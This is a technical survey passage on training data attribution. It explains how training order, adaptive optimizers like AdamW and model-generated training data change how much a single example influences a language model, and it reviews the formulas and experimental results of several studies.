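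Sampling is not the only difficulty, because the pull γ and the overall sharpness of the distribution also help define the target. Researchers have no established way to choose them, and different choices correspond to different questions about the model. A strong pull keeps the samples close to the trained parameters, so in the two-valley example they would all lie around 1.005 and the predicted shift would again be about −0.01. The method avoids inverting a singular matrix, but its local form still describes the neighbourhood of a model that has already learned from the example.

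## How training order changes an example's effect

If training uses the same text at two different steps, the two uses may affect the model differently, but a score computed only from the finished model will be the same for both. Measuring how much of each effect survives requires tracking it from the step where it occurred to the end of training.

### Following one update through later steps

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, did this for plain SGD by comparing the original run with one in which they remove example z from step s and replay everything else. Let Δₜ be the second run's parameters minus the first run's at step t. The difference is zero up to step s. At that step the first run moves by −(ηₛ/b) ∇ℓ(θₛ, z) because of z, where b is the batch size, and the second run does not. Hence

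Δₛ₊₁ = (ηₛ/b) ∇ℓ(θₛ, z)

From then on both runs train on identical batches, but from slightly different parameters, so their gradients differ too. To first order, the difference between the gradients is HₜΔₜ, where Hₜ is the curvature of the loss on that step's batch. Each run subtracts the learning rate times its own gradient, which gives

Δₜ₊₁ ≈ Δₜ − ηₜHₜΔₜ = (I − ηₜHₜ)Δₜ

Every later step therefore multiplies the difference by another matrix of the form I − ηH. The product of these matrices is the chain in the unrolling formula.

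As in the two-parameter model, each step multiplies what remains of an earlier update by 1 − ηh along a direction of constant curvature h. The table shows three updates of equal size over 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Curvature | Factor per step | Share of the update left after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.00001 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.95 |
| −0.5 | 1.05 | 11.5 |

Suppose three examples each cause one of these updates, and the query loss has the same slope in all three directions. The examples then have equal gradient similarity to the query. But fifty steps later, the example that caused the update in the downward-curving direction has about 12 times the effect of the one for the nearly flat direction, and the one for the steep direction has almost no effect.

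Whether an example has more effect early or late in training also depends on the curvature. In the steep direction, later steps shrink an update. An update made five steps before the end of training keeps a third of its size, so a late example matters far more than an early one. In the downward-curving direction, an early example matters more because training has longer to enlarge its update. The order of the later batches can also matter, since multiplying the same matrices in a different order generally gives a different product.

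Hara and colleagues compute the scores by working backwards through the training steps. They start with the query gradient at the final parameters and multiply it by the matrix of each step in turn, from last to first. At each step, they take the dot product of the resulting vector with the gradients of the examples in that batch. One pass back through training scores all the training examples for one query. The method requires only products of the Hessian and a vector, so the program never has to build the Hessian itself. It also requires the parameters from every step, which would take an enormous amount of storage for a large language model.

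To test the scores, Hara and colleagues trained small models on 200 examples, then retrained them with each example left out in turn. They compared the predicted and actual parameter shifts, measured along the gradient of the validation loss. For logistic regression, the rank correlation (here Kendall's tau, which also runs from −1 to 1) was between 0.93 and 0.95 on three datasets. For a small neural network, following the training run gave correlations of 0.75 on census records and 0.45 on both newsgroup posts and handwritten digits, higher than the influence function's 0.54, 0.37 and 0.27. But these networks trained for only 100 steps, and the linear prediction had already lost much of its accuracy on two of the three datasets. Its error can grow with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps.

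In a second experiment, the researchers looked for harmful images in larger datasets and found that tracing only the last of 20 passes through the data worked about as well as tracing all of them. Their main retraining test also removed the chosen images only from the last pass, so it was poorly suited to detecting any effect of the earlier passes. The result is therefore weak evidence that earlier passes hardly matter.

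### What TracIn leaves out

TracIn uses only the dot product of the two gradients at each step, so it gives the three examples in the table equal scores. For an example in the last step of training, the score matches the first-order effect of removing the example from that step. For an example in an earlier step, the score omits the product of matrices and uses the query gradient at that step instead of at the end of training.

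Garima and colleagues described the product as a way to trace an example's effect through batches that do not contain it. They considered it less relevant to their problem because the exact form of TracIn already requires knowing the query before training begins. They also suggested that the checkpoint version of TracIn is in a sense better because it ignores the order of the data, which would differ in another run.

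That argument is sensible if the target is an average over runs, but averaging over orders does not remove the effect of later training. Suppose an example is equally likely to come at any of 50 steps, so that between 0 and 49 steps follow it. On average, 10% of its update remains in the direction with curvature 2 and 98% in the direction with curvature 0.01, while in the direction with curvature −0.5 the update grows to 4.2 times its original size. Wang and colleagues show more generally that if the example's position is random, and one treats the parameters, curvature and learning rate as constant throughout the run, the average first-order effect approaches the influence function as the run gets longer. So a score that ignores order still needs a curvature correction, which TracIn does not have.

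Gradient similarity also depends on the training path, because its value changes with the checkpoints used to compute the gradients. LESS, a method for selecting fine-tuning data, adds up cosine similarities over the checkpoints of a short warm-up run. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Target Select for Itself*, repeated the warm-up on six different sets of data while keeping the candidate texts, the target examples and the scoring rule the same. Any two warm-ups shared between 7% and 67% of their 500 highest-scoring texts. Models trained on the different selections scored between 57.4 and 62.6 on a question-answering test. LESS chooses data for a future run, so it has no recorded path to follow, and its selection depends partly on the choice of warm-up data.

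### Later examples that replace earlier ones

Wang and colleagues made the propagation product practical to compute for language models. They split the unrolling formula into the query gradient and the rest, which they call the training example's data value embedding. A developer can compute this vector before knowing any query, then score the example for each new query with a single dot product.

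To compute the embeddings, they replace the curvature of each batch with a sum of terms g gᵀ, one for each example in the batch, where g is that example's gradient. Multiplying an update v by I − η g gᵀ gives v − η(g · v)g, which takes away part of the update along g. The amount taken away depends on the dot product g · v, that is, on the gradient similarity between the earlier and the later example. Working through all the later steps gives

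embedding(z) = ηₛ ∇ℓ(θₛ, z) − ηₛ Σ [∇ℓ(θₜ, z′) · ∇ℓ(θₛ, z)] embedding(z′)

where the sum covers every example z′ used at a later step t.

Gradient similarity thus enters the calculation twice. An example has more influence if its gradient is similar to the query's, but less if it is similar to those of later training examples, because the model learns much the same thing from them. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an early text on quantum computing loses most of its influence if many texts on the subject follow, but keeps it if few do. They distinguish this from forgetting, since the model may still retain the material well without depending on the early text for it.

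The sum of terms g gᵀ that replaces the curvature never has negative eigenvalues, so the embedding can't represent the growth in the last row of the table.

The method saves compressed gradients during training and then works backwards through them once. This took about 170 gigabytes of storage for Pythia-410M, a 410-million-parameter language model, trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. A fast implementation of the influence function needed the same storage but processed examples at a sixteenth of the speed, because it had to recompute every gradient at the final checkpoint.

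Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing images from the training data and retraining small classifiers of handwritten digits with plain SGD. They removed 100 random images, one at a time, either from the last pass through the data or from all ten passes. For a small convolutional network, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.82 for removal from the last pass and 0.68 for removal from all ten. For a simpler network, the influence function's predictions had almost no correlation with the actual effects. These tests support the method for short training runs with plain SGD. The language models were trained with AdamW, an adaptive optimizer. Wang and colleagues used the SGD formula as an approximation for these models and did not check individual scores by retraining.

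### Early, middle and late training

With these scores, Wang and colleagues estimated how much each batch contributed to the final model's loss on held-out text. For Pythia-410M they found three phases:

- In a very short phase at the start, while the loss fell rapidly, the scores were extremely high.
- A long stretch from early to middle training had low scores.
- After that, the scores rose gradually, so that later batches mattered more.

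They attribute the pattern to the size of the gradients. Gradients start large and shrink quickly, and the estimated curvature shrinks with them, so later training removes less of the effect of the first updates. In the middle of training, gradient size hardly changes between steps, so a batch loses more of its effect the more steps follow it.

They divided each batch's score by its learning rate, so the curve shows influence per unit of learning rate. This overstates the actual effect of batches from the warm-up, when the learning rate is still rising from a low value, relative to batches at its peak. The late rise did not appear when they continued training a finished GPT-2 on the Pile.

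A separate experiment supports the emphasis on early and late training. Wang and colleagues formed each batch by drawing twice as many texts as they needed and keeping those whose gradients were most similar to the gradient of a held-out batch. Selecting texts this way only during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement from doing so throughout training. Selecting them only in the early phase gave about half. The experiment used real training runs, but it tested the choice of whole batches, so it is only weak evidence about the effect of single texts.

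Timing can also affect whether a training passage gets the highest influence score when the query is an exact copy of it. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 for three passes over Wikipedia articles and used a copy of a training passage about a military video game as the query. After the second and third passes, the training passage had the highest score. After the first pass, a passage about the history of war ranked above it, because the video game passage had come during the low-influence phase.

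Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, reached a different conclusion about early data. For models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters, they measured the final model's loss on every training batch and plotted it in training order. The models did about as well on early batches as on text they had never seen. The loss was lowest on batches from later in training, often somewhat before the end. They then tested where to place a block of code-rich text, using ten runs for each learning-rate schedule. The final loss on code was lowest when the block came where the curve was lowest. If the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of the run, the best place was before the drop.

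The two findings are compatible because the queries differ. Bergsma and colleagues ask how well the model does on the batch itself, whereas Wang and colleagues ask how much the batch helped with text in general. The first batches may teach abilities that all later learning builds on, even though the model retains almost nothing of their specific content. An auditor who wants to know where a specific sentence came from is asking something closer to Bergsma and colleagues' question.

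Experiments with repeated texts show the same fading. *Hubble* (2025) trained models on data with passages inserted up to 256 times. Memorization of the most repeated passages peaked once training had used all the copies, then declined. Models that received inserted texts only early in training did worse on the memorization tests than models that received them late.

### One passage at step 200

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured the effect of a single exposure directly. They trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens of web text, using eight random seeds and four conditions per seed. In three conditions, they replaced one of the 256 rows in the batch at step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate reached its peak. The new row contained a 194-token passage surrounded by a fixed context. In the fourth condition, they kept the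 original row.

One passage told the true story of Jimmie Nicol, who briefly replaced Ringo Starr as the Beatles' drummer. Another described an invented session pianist, and the third consisted of random characters. Speck and Shepard chose the two prose passages to change the gradient of the whole batch by the same amount, to within 0.14%. Training was deterministic, and the four runs for each seed had identical parameters just before the replacement, so any later difference came from that one row.

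To isolate what the model learned from a particular passage, the researchers compared the run trained on it with the run trained on the other prose passage. The difference in loss is in nats, the unit for loss calculated with the natural logarithm. A positive number means the run trained on the passage predicted it better. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting.

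| Passage | Difference after 50 steps | Difference at the end | Minimum detectable effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented pianist | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| Real drummer | 0.044 | −0.009 | 0.079 |

After 50 steps, the effect was present for both passages and in all eight seeds. It was equivalent to raising the probability of each token in the passage by about 4%. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect it (p-values of 0.25 and 0.71).

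The evidence for fading is stronger for the invented pianist than for the drummer. If the pianist's effect of 0.039 had lasted, the experiment would probably have found it, because the minimum detectable effect was 0.025. For the drummer, the minimum at the end is almost twice the original effect, so the experiment would more likely than not have missed the effect even if it had persisted in full.

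The parameters, by contrast, moved further apart as training continued. Fifty steps after the pianist passage was inserted, the distance between the run with it and the run with the original row was 1.4. By the end it was 237, and averaged over the three inserted passages it was 44% of the distance between runs with different seeds. The passage's content hardly affected this distance, since random characters produced almost the same one. The models' behaviour differed much less. When Speck and Shepard moved in a straight line from one model's parameters to the other's, the loss rose 0.15 nats above the level expected from the two ends, compared with 4.93 nats between different seeds.

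This growth in distance makes it hard to interpret the effect of literally removing an example at a specific step. At the end of training, runs with an inserted row differed from runs without one by up to 0.052 nats on a passage that was not in their training data. That is more than either passage's own effect after 50 steps. A method could therefore predict such a difference correctly without providing any information about the content of the removed text. Comparing two runs that each received an insertion cancels the part of the effect common to both.

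Speck and Shepard computed no influence scores, so their experiment provides evidence about the effect that influence methods try to estimate but doesn't test any method. It shows that the true passage-specific effect of one early exposure can become too small to detect. When that happens, a method is wrong if it gives the passage a large score for influencing the model's reproduction of its wording. They tested one pair of prose passages, one model size and one insertion step, and added the passage measurements after registering their plan.

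A larger experiment found effects too small for eight seeds to detect. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, 2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They sorted documents into 7,814 pairs matched for subject and difficulty and inserted one randomly chosen document from each pair. They compared the resulting model with the released one, which had trained on the same data without the insertions. For new documents that the model trained on once, the average effect at the end of training was 0.022 nats per token, which is below both minimum detectable effects in the table.

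The matched partners were essential because even research papers that neither model had trained on became easier to predict, by 0.042 nats per token. This happened because the new model had trained on thousands of similar inserted papers. This general gain is larger than the 0.023 nats per token that an inserted paper gained over its partner. The experiment therefore measures the average extra effect of training on a document when the model also trains on many related documents.

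Banaei and colleagues also followed the effect over time. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 steps kept at most 21% of their peak effect, yet the final effect depended only weakly on when a document appeared in training. The unrolling formula suggests an explanation. The learning rate fell steadily to zero, so earlier documents caused larger updates, but their effects also had more training steps in which to fade. Fading can also be slow. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with the developer's standard recipe, 89% of the average effect remained.

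### When the model's behaviour shapes its later data

All the comparisons so far keep the later data fixed. This is reasonable when a developer collects the corpus in advance, but many language models also learn from their own outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the next update makes high-scoring answers more likely. An early example then affects the final model both by changing the parameters and by changing the answers the model later learns from.

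Order matters in this kind of training even when the data is fixed. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) compares fine-tuning a language model on the same solutions to coding problems in their original order and in shuffled order. Both models fitted the current batch about equally well. The model trained on shuffled data kept a lower loss on earlier solutions, while the other model's loss on them stopped falling and began to rise.

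*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* distinguishes two counterfactuals for training in which the model generates its later training data. Replay removes an example's update and trains on the recorded later data. An intervention removes the update and lets the changed model generate new data. The effect of an intervention is the average replay effect plus a correction for the change in later data.

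The correction can reverse the sign of an example's estimated effect. Suppose that after an early example, the model generates either useful or poor training data, and that its final score is 0.8 with useful data and 0.2 with poor data. With the early example, the model generates useful data 70% of the time, so its average final score is 0.62. Without it, the model generates useful data only 40% of the time, but its score is 0.05 higher with either kind of data. Replay estimates that removing the example changes the score by +0.05, so the example appears harmful. Removing it actually lowers the average to 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.49. The full effect of removal is −0.13, the sum of +0.05 from replay and −0.18 from the change in data.

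*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* proves that the two effects can have opposite signs even in a problem with two rounds and two possible actions. More replaying cannot solve this in general, because it does not show how the intervention would change the probability of each sequence of later data. Two training environments can have the same original probability for every sequence, and the altered learner can respond to each sequence in the same way in both, yet the intervention can have different effects.

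Recorded data can be enough to determine an example's effect if the model influences later data only through its choice of answers, with known probabilities, and prompts and grades do not otherwise depend on it. An investigator can then reweight each recorded sequence by how much more or less likely the altered model would have been to produce its answers, provided that the original model had some chance of producing any answer the altered model could give. Replay without reweighting is also a good approximation if the learning rate is small and no answer's probability is close to 0 or 1, because the error then shrinks with the square of the learning rate. If the choice of prompts depends on the model's current state in an unknown way, the recorded data no longer determine the effect, and the investigator would have to let the altered model collect its data again.

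## How adaptive optimizers change an example's effect

The derivations of gradient similarity and of the propagation product assume plain SGD, but developers train most large language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) compared Adam with SGD for fine-tuning a language model to follow instructions, and found average benchmark scores of 46.9 with Adam and 44.0 with SGD. Adam rescales every gradient and mixes it with earlier ones, so an example's raw gradient no longer shows how training on that example moved the parameters.

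### The AdamW update

Adam is called an adaptive optimizer because it gives each parameter its own step size, which depends on the gradients that parameter has recently received. It keeps two running averages for every parameter. If gₜ is the gradient of the batch loss at step t, they are

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

Here m averages the gradients (the first moment) and v averages their squares, entry by entry (the second moment). Developers often set β₁ to 0.9, so m mostly reflects the last ten or so steps. Common values of β₂ range from 0.95 to 0.999, and at 0.999, v reflects about the last thousand steps.

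Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small early in training. Adam corrects this by dividing each one by the total weight it has given to gradients so far. With steps counted from 0, the corrected values are m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ⁺¹) and v̂ₜ = vₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ⁺¹). Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, then write the AdamW update as

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηₜλ)θₜ − ηₜ m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

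where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. At the very first step, m̂ equals the gradient and √v̂ equals its absolute value, so every parameter moves by almost exactly η, however large or small its gradient is.

The factor 1 − ηₜλ is the weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every step. AdamW applies it directly to the parameters, so it doesn't pass through the two averages. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) points out that within a single step, weight decay adds the same amount to every candidate example's score, so it doesn't change their ranking. Over many steps, it also shrinks the difference between runs with and without an example. At a learning rate of 0.0003 and a λ of 0.1, weight decay alone would leave 74% of that difference after 10,000 steps.

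### How the scaling reorders examples

Dividing by √v̂ can reverse the ranking of two examples. Suppose the query gradient is (1, 1) and √v̂ is (10, 0.1), so gradients are usually about 10 for the first parameter and about 0.1 for the second. Example C has gradient (4, 0) and example D has gradient (0, 0.2).

| Score | Example C | Example D |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product of the raw gradients | 4 | 0.2 |
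| Dot product after Adam's scaling | 0.4 | 2 |

C is twenty times as influential as D by raw gradient, but D is five times as influential as C after the scaling. The order reverses because C's gradient, though large, is less than half the usual size for its parameter, while D's is twice the usual size for its own.

A matrix that rescales gradients in this way is called a preconditioner. The inverse Hessian is also one, and it reversed a ranking in the earlier two-parameter model, but for a different reason. Adam's scaling changes how far an example moves the parameters, whereas curvature determines how much of that movement remains after later training.

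Take a single parameter with curvature h and a constant root second moment s, and ignore the averaging of gradients. An example with gradient g gives a push of ηg/s, and each later step multiplies what remains of it by 1 − ηh/s. If the example returns at every step and training is stable, its pushes add up to

(ηg/s) / (ηh/s) = g/h

The root second moment cancels, which leaves the curvature-corrected score. The choice of optimizer therefore does not change an example's effect in a convex problem trained to its minimum. The choice does matter when training uses an example only once or stops early, as it usually does for language models. In a network with many minima, the optimizer can also affect which minimum training reaches.

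### Removing an example from an AdamW step

In plain SGD, removing an example from a batch of size b subtracts η/b times its gradient from the update. The same subtraction doesn't work for Adam, because the example also contributed to the second moment.

Suppose the first batch of a run contains two examples with gradients of 3 and 1 for one parameter, so the batch gradient is their average, 2. The next batch has gradient 1. Removing the example with gradient 3 lowers the first batch gradient to 0.5, because the sum is still divided by 2. For simplicity, the second batch gradient stays at 1. The table shows how much the parameter decreases, with β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and no weight decay.

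| Run | Batch gradients | SGD, both steps | Adam, step 1 | Adam, step 2 | Adam, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the example | 2, then 1 | 3η | η | 0.932η | 1.932η |
| Without it | 0.5, then 1 | 1.5η | η | 0.965η | 1.965η |

The example's gradient pushes the parameter down. Under SGD, removing the example halves the downward movement. Under Adam, removing it makes the parameter move down slightly further, because m̂ at the second step falls by 48% while √v̂ falls by 50%, which makes that step longer.

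This case is extreme because it comes from the start of training, when the averages contain almost nothing else. Later in training, when the start-up corrections are negligible, differentiating the update rule gives the immediate effect of removing example z on one parameter:

change ≈ (η/√v̂) · (g_z/b) · [(1 − β₁) − (1 − β₂) m̂g/v̂]

Here g_z is the example's gradient and g is the gradient of the whole batch. The first term in the square brackets comes from the change in m and the second from the change in v. An example's effect therefore depends on the rest of its batch and on earlier batches. When m̂g/v̂ is about 1, the second term is 1% of the first for β₂ = 0.999 and 50% for β₂ = 0.95. Many scores treat v̂ as fixed, which can be harmless in one training run and seriously wrong in another.

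The formula covers only the step at which training used the example. With β₁ = 0.9, that step applies a tenth of the example's gradient, and later steps apply the rest as its weight in the average decays. The example's effect on v lasts longer and changes how Adam scales the gradients of later batches. To follow an example's effect, one has to track how it changes the parameters, m and v together. Exact differentiation through training also tracks all three, which Ilyas and Engstrom treat as a single state that each step updates.

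*Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (Liu and Li, 2026) measures how these delayed effects develop. Liu and Li swapped one batch for another at a single step, kept all later batches the same, and recorded the change in a test loss. In simple quadratic problems, they also disturbed the parameters, m and v one at a time. The resulting shift in the parameters was largest after about 6 steps when they disturbed the parameters themselves, 16 when they disturbed m, and 26 when they disturbed v.

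Liu and Li then tried to rank batches by the largest change in loss that each caused within 12 steps. For two small image classifiers, the exact change after one step had rank correlations of only 0.55 and 0.57 with this maximum. A linear prediction that followed the parameters and both averages reached 0.89 and 0.76. Some of this improvement comes from following the curvature of the loss, which would matter under SGD too. For Pythia language models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a numerical version of the linear prediction had median correlations between 0.71 and 0.83 over 8 steps. They compared only eight batches for each model and dataset, and they changed whole batches, which has a much larger effect than removing one text.

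### Tests against step-specific removal

Deng and colleagues tested how much an AdamW formula improves predictions for single examples. They divide the error of methods that follow the training run into three kinds:

- Config-level error arises when the formula assumes a different training procedure from the real one, such as another optimizer or learning-rate schedule.
- Algorithm-level error comes from mathematical approximations, mainly the use of a derivative to predict a complete removal.
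- System-level error comes from rounding and from graphics processors that give slightly different results each time. It affects retraining too, and Deng and colleagues found it to be small.

A developer with a full training log can reproduce the batches and learning rates exactly. The optimizer is harder to correct for, and existing methods used the SGD formula even for models trained with AdamW. Deng and colleagues therefore derived a version for AdamW, called AdamW-influence. It subtracts the example's share from the batch gradient and follows the resulting changes in m, v and the parameters to the end of training. Like the data value embedding of Wang and colleagues, it needs only one pass back through the run, but that pass takes about three times as much memory and computation.

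The table gives rank correlations between predicted effects and the actual effects of step-specific removal in models trained with AdamW.

| Model | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
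| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

For each language model, 50 random training examples were removed, one at a time, and the correlation was averaged over 256 queries. The AdamW formula was better in every setting, and for the language models it raised the correlation by 74% to 111%.

The SGD formula in this comparison is the data value embedding. It is a stronger baseline than gradient similarity because it already tracks each update's effect through later training. Deng and colleagues did not include gradient similarity in these tests, so the correlations of 0.16 to 0.48 for language models do not measure its accuracy.

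When Deng and colleagues trained the digit classifiers with plain SGD instead, the SGD formula did better than the AdamW formula. For the convolutional network at a learning rate of 0.001, the SGD formula reached 0.81 and the AdamW formula 0.04. The AdamW formula's earlier advantage therefore comes from matching the optimizer that trained the model. This is strong evidence that a score derived for one optimizer can fail for another, even when it accounts for later training.

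The AdamW predictions for Llama are still poor at the higher learning rate. Part of the error may come from compression. The usual random projection mixes parameters together, but Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a different number. Deng and colleagues therefore average the scores from ten small random subsets of the parameters instead. The Llama runs also used gradient clipping, which caps the size of the batch gradient. Removing one example can change how much clipping shrinks the other examples' gradients, and the derivation has no term for this.

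### Learning rate and the number of remaining steps

Once the formula matches the optimizer, most of the remaining error comes from linearization. Each step adds a small error, which grows with the learning rate, and these errors accumulate until the end of training. Deng and colleagues compared three learning rates on the digit classifiers. At all three, the predictions ranked the examples within each batch almost perfectly for batches used in the last few steps. Predictions for earlier batches were less accurate, especially at high learning rates.

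In Deng and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, lengthening the run hurt the AdamW formula much more at the higher learning rate. With texts of 256 tokens, they doubled the training set from 512 to 1,024 texts, which lengthened the run from 48 steps to 96. The formula's correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.33 at a learning rate of 0.0001, but only from 0.81 to 0.79 at 0.00001. Pretraining runs have many thousands of steps and often use higher learning rates than these, so the good results for short fine-tuning runs are weak evidence of how well the method would work for pretraining.

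Accounting for the optimizer also doesn't correct errors caused by the linear approximation. For a small digit classifier, Deng and colleagues split the SGD formula's error into a part that the AdamW formula corrects and a part that remains. The correctable share was larger at low learning rates and late in training. At high learning rates with many steps left, the linear approximation fails for both formulas.

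Measuring the error for a particular example would normally require retraining, so Deng and colleagues derived an estimate that needs only the original run. If d is the predicted displacement of the parameters at step t, the error that this step adds for parameter i is roughly proportional to

ηₜ ( ‖d‖²/√v̂ᵢ + (Hd)ᵢ²/v̂ᵢ )

where H is the curvature of the loss on that step's batch. The first term comes from changes in the curvature as the parameters move, which also cause errors under SGD. The second comes from the squared gradients in Adam's denominator. The estimate adds these errors over the remaining steps.

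Doubling the displacement doubles the predicted effect but quadruples the estimated error. A linear prediction therefore has the largest relative error for the examples that move a model the most. This is awkward for an auditor, who usually cares most about the examples with the largest effects.

The estimate had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true error on two small digit classifiers at two learning rates. It can help identify unreliable scores, but requires one extra product of the Hessian and a vector per step. It also measures error in the parameters, which may be large even when the error in the query loss is small. To compute it, Deng and colleagues assumed that later training neither shrinks nor enlarges the errors, and they did not test it on language models.

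### Whether data has the same value under SGD and Adam

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* whether the same data has the same value under both optimizers. They measure an example's value with the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average improvement from adding the example to a random selection of the others, with every selection size counting equally. The leave-one-out effect, by contrast, considers only removal from the full dataset.

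Computing Shapley values exactly would require training a model on every possible subset of the training data. The in-run version divides the change in query loss at each step of a single run among the examples, then sums each example's shares. For plain SGD, its first-order form is close to step-by-step TracIn, so unlike the SGD formula that Deng and colleagues tested, it doesn't account for how later training changes an update's effect. Ding and colleagues derived a version for Adam that replaces the example's gradient with an Adam update.

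They report several correlations, which measure different things:

| Quantities compared | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| Shapley values from retraining with SGD and from retraining with Adam | 0.06 |
| In-run scores from an SGD run and from a separate Adam run | 0.11 (apparently) |
| SGD-based scores and the actual effects of single Adam updates | 0.84 or 0.74 |
| Adam-based scores and the actual effects of single Adam updates | above 0.99 |

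The correlation of 0.06 is between two sets of Shapley values, one for each optimizer, which Ding and colleagues estimated by retraining on random subsets, without gradient-based scores. The low correlation suggests that an example's value depends on the optimizer, but estimates of this kind are noisy. Ding and colleagues don't report how well two sets of estimates agree when the optimizer is the same, so noise could account for much of the disagreement.

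The meaning of 0.11 is less clear. The abstract presents it as the correlation between SGD-based scores and true contributions under Adam, but the results section does not repeat the number. It seems to come from a plot that, according to the accompanying text, compares scores from independent Adam and SGD runs. If so, 0.11 measures how closely the scores from two different runs agree, and it can't be used to judge how accurate the SGD formula is within an Adam run.

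To test accuracy within a run, Ding and colleagues applied one-step Adam updates and measured the change in loss. The results section reports a correlation of 0.84 between the SGD-based scores and these changes. The introduction gives 0.74 for what appears to be the same comparison, without explaining the difference. Both numbers are far higher than 0.11, so the SGD formula can be a fair guide to the immediate effect of an Adam update. It was less reliable when Ding and colleagues varied the learning rate.

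The Adam-based scores reached 0.999 in the same test. The test measures the change in loss right after one update, so the result confirms that a first-order expansion is accurate over a single step, much as Garima and colleagues found for SGD. It does not show whether the scores predict the results of retraining, which also depend on how later steps change each example's effect.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether the scores are useful in two experiments with DistilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million parameters. They trained the model, asked a chatbot to write new sentences based on individual training texts, and checked how highly each method ranked the original text among about 1,000 candidates. When the new sentences shared only the original's topic, the original's average rank was 69 with the Adam-based scores and 233 with the SGD-based ones. For near copies, the average ranks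 were 3 and 166, while BM25, a standard keyword search that uses no gradients, always put the original first. Finding a related text is a different task from predicting the effect of removing it from the training data.

In the other experiment, Ding and colleagues removed low-scoring examples from a dataset of film-review sentences and retrained a classifier with AdamW. Accuracy was 88.8% after removing the lowest-scoring 10%, compared with 87.0% after removing a random 10%. When they repeated the procedure with SGD for both scoring and retraining, the accuracies were lower throughout. They take this as evidence that scores don't carry over between optimizers, but they never used SGD-based scores to choose data for an AdamW run. The lower accuracies may only show that SGD trained a worse classifier.

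### Optimizer-aware scores for choosing data

Developers more often use optimizer-aware scores to choose training data than to explain a finished model. LESS scores a candidate text by

LESS(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(∇ℓ(θᵢ, q), Γ(θᵢ, z))

where i runs over the checkpoints of the warm-up run and Γ is the update that Adam would make if z were the whole batch. Only the candidate's side of the comparison uses Adam's scaling, because the query gradient just measures how the loss responds to a movement of the parameters. Xia and colleagues use the cosine because the gradient of a long answer, averaged over its tokens, tends to be small, and a dot product would therefore favour short answers.

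Γ includes the running average m from the warm-up run. With β₁ = 0.9, this average has nine times the weight of the candidate's own gradient. Every candidate's update thus contains the same large contribution from other texts, which would remain even if training had never used the candidate. LESS measures whether the next step would point in a useful direction, not how much the candidate would change that step. Xia and colleagues state that this kind of score does not permit counterfactual reasoning.

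Correcting for Adam improved data selection only modestly. Xia and colleagues used each of three formulas to select 5% of an instruction dataset, then fine-tuned a model on each selection. The average score on three benchmarks was 46.0 for random data, 47.8 for a formula that used only the signs of the gradients, 49.7 for the SGD formula and 50.5 for the Adam formula. The SGD formula therefore achieved about four fifths of the Adam formula's improvement over random data. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* interprets these results as showing that the Adam correction makes the scores more accurate, but that the simpler formula keeps most of their practical value.

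Deng and colleagues also compared methods for choosing data by fine-tuning Llama 3.2-1B on the half of an instruction dataset that each method ranked highest. They then measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on a question-answering test. When they selected the data before training, perplexity was 2.15 with TracIn and 1.96 with AdamW-influence. The improvement could come from correcting for AdamW or from following later steps, since TracIn does neither. When they selected data during training, both formulas accounted for a few later steps, and perplexity was 2.03 with the SGD formula and 1.89 with the AdamW one.

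The best score for choosing data need not be the one that matches the optimizer. *OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) pretrained language models of 124 and 720 million parameters with five optimizers, using scores to select the texts for each batch. One optimizer, Muon, adjusts each weight matrix's update as a whole so that it is about equally strong in every direction. Even for models trained with Muon, scores with AdamW's scaling selected better data than scores with Muon's. Successful selection is therefore weak evidence that the scores predict the effects of individual texts.

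Outside investigators may not have the data needed for Adam's scaling, which requires the saved running averages as well as the parameters. Xia and colleagues didn't have the averages from the original training of the Llama 2 models, so they had to use the SGD formula when they skipped the warm-up run and scored data with the released models directly. An auditor with only a published checkpoint would have to do the same or estimate the averages from new data.

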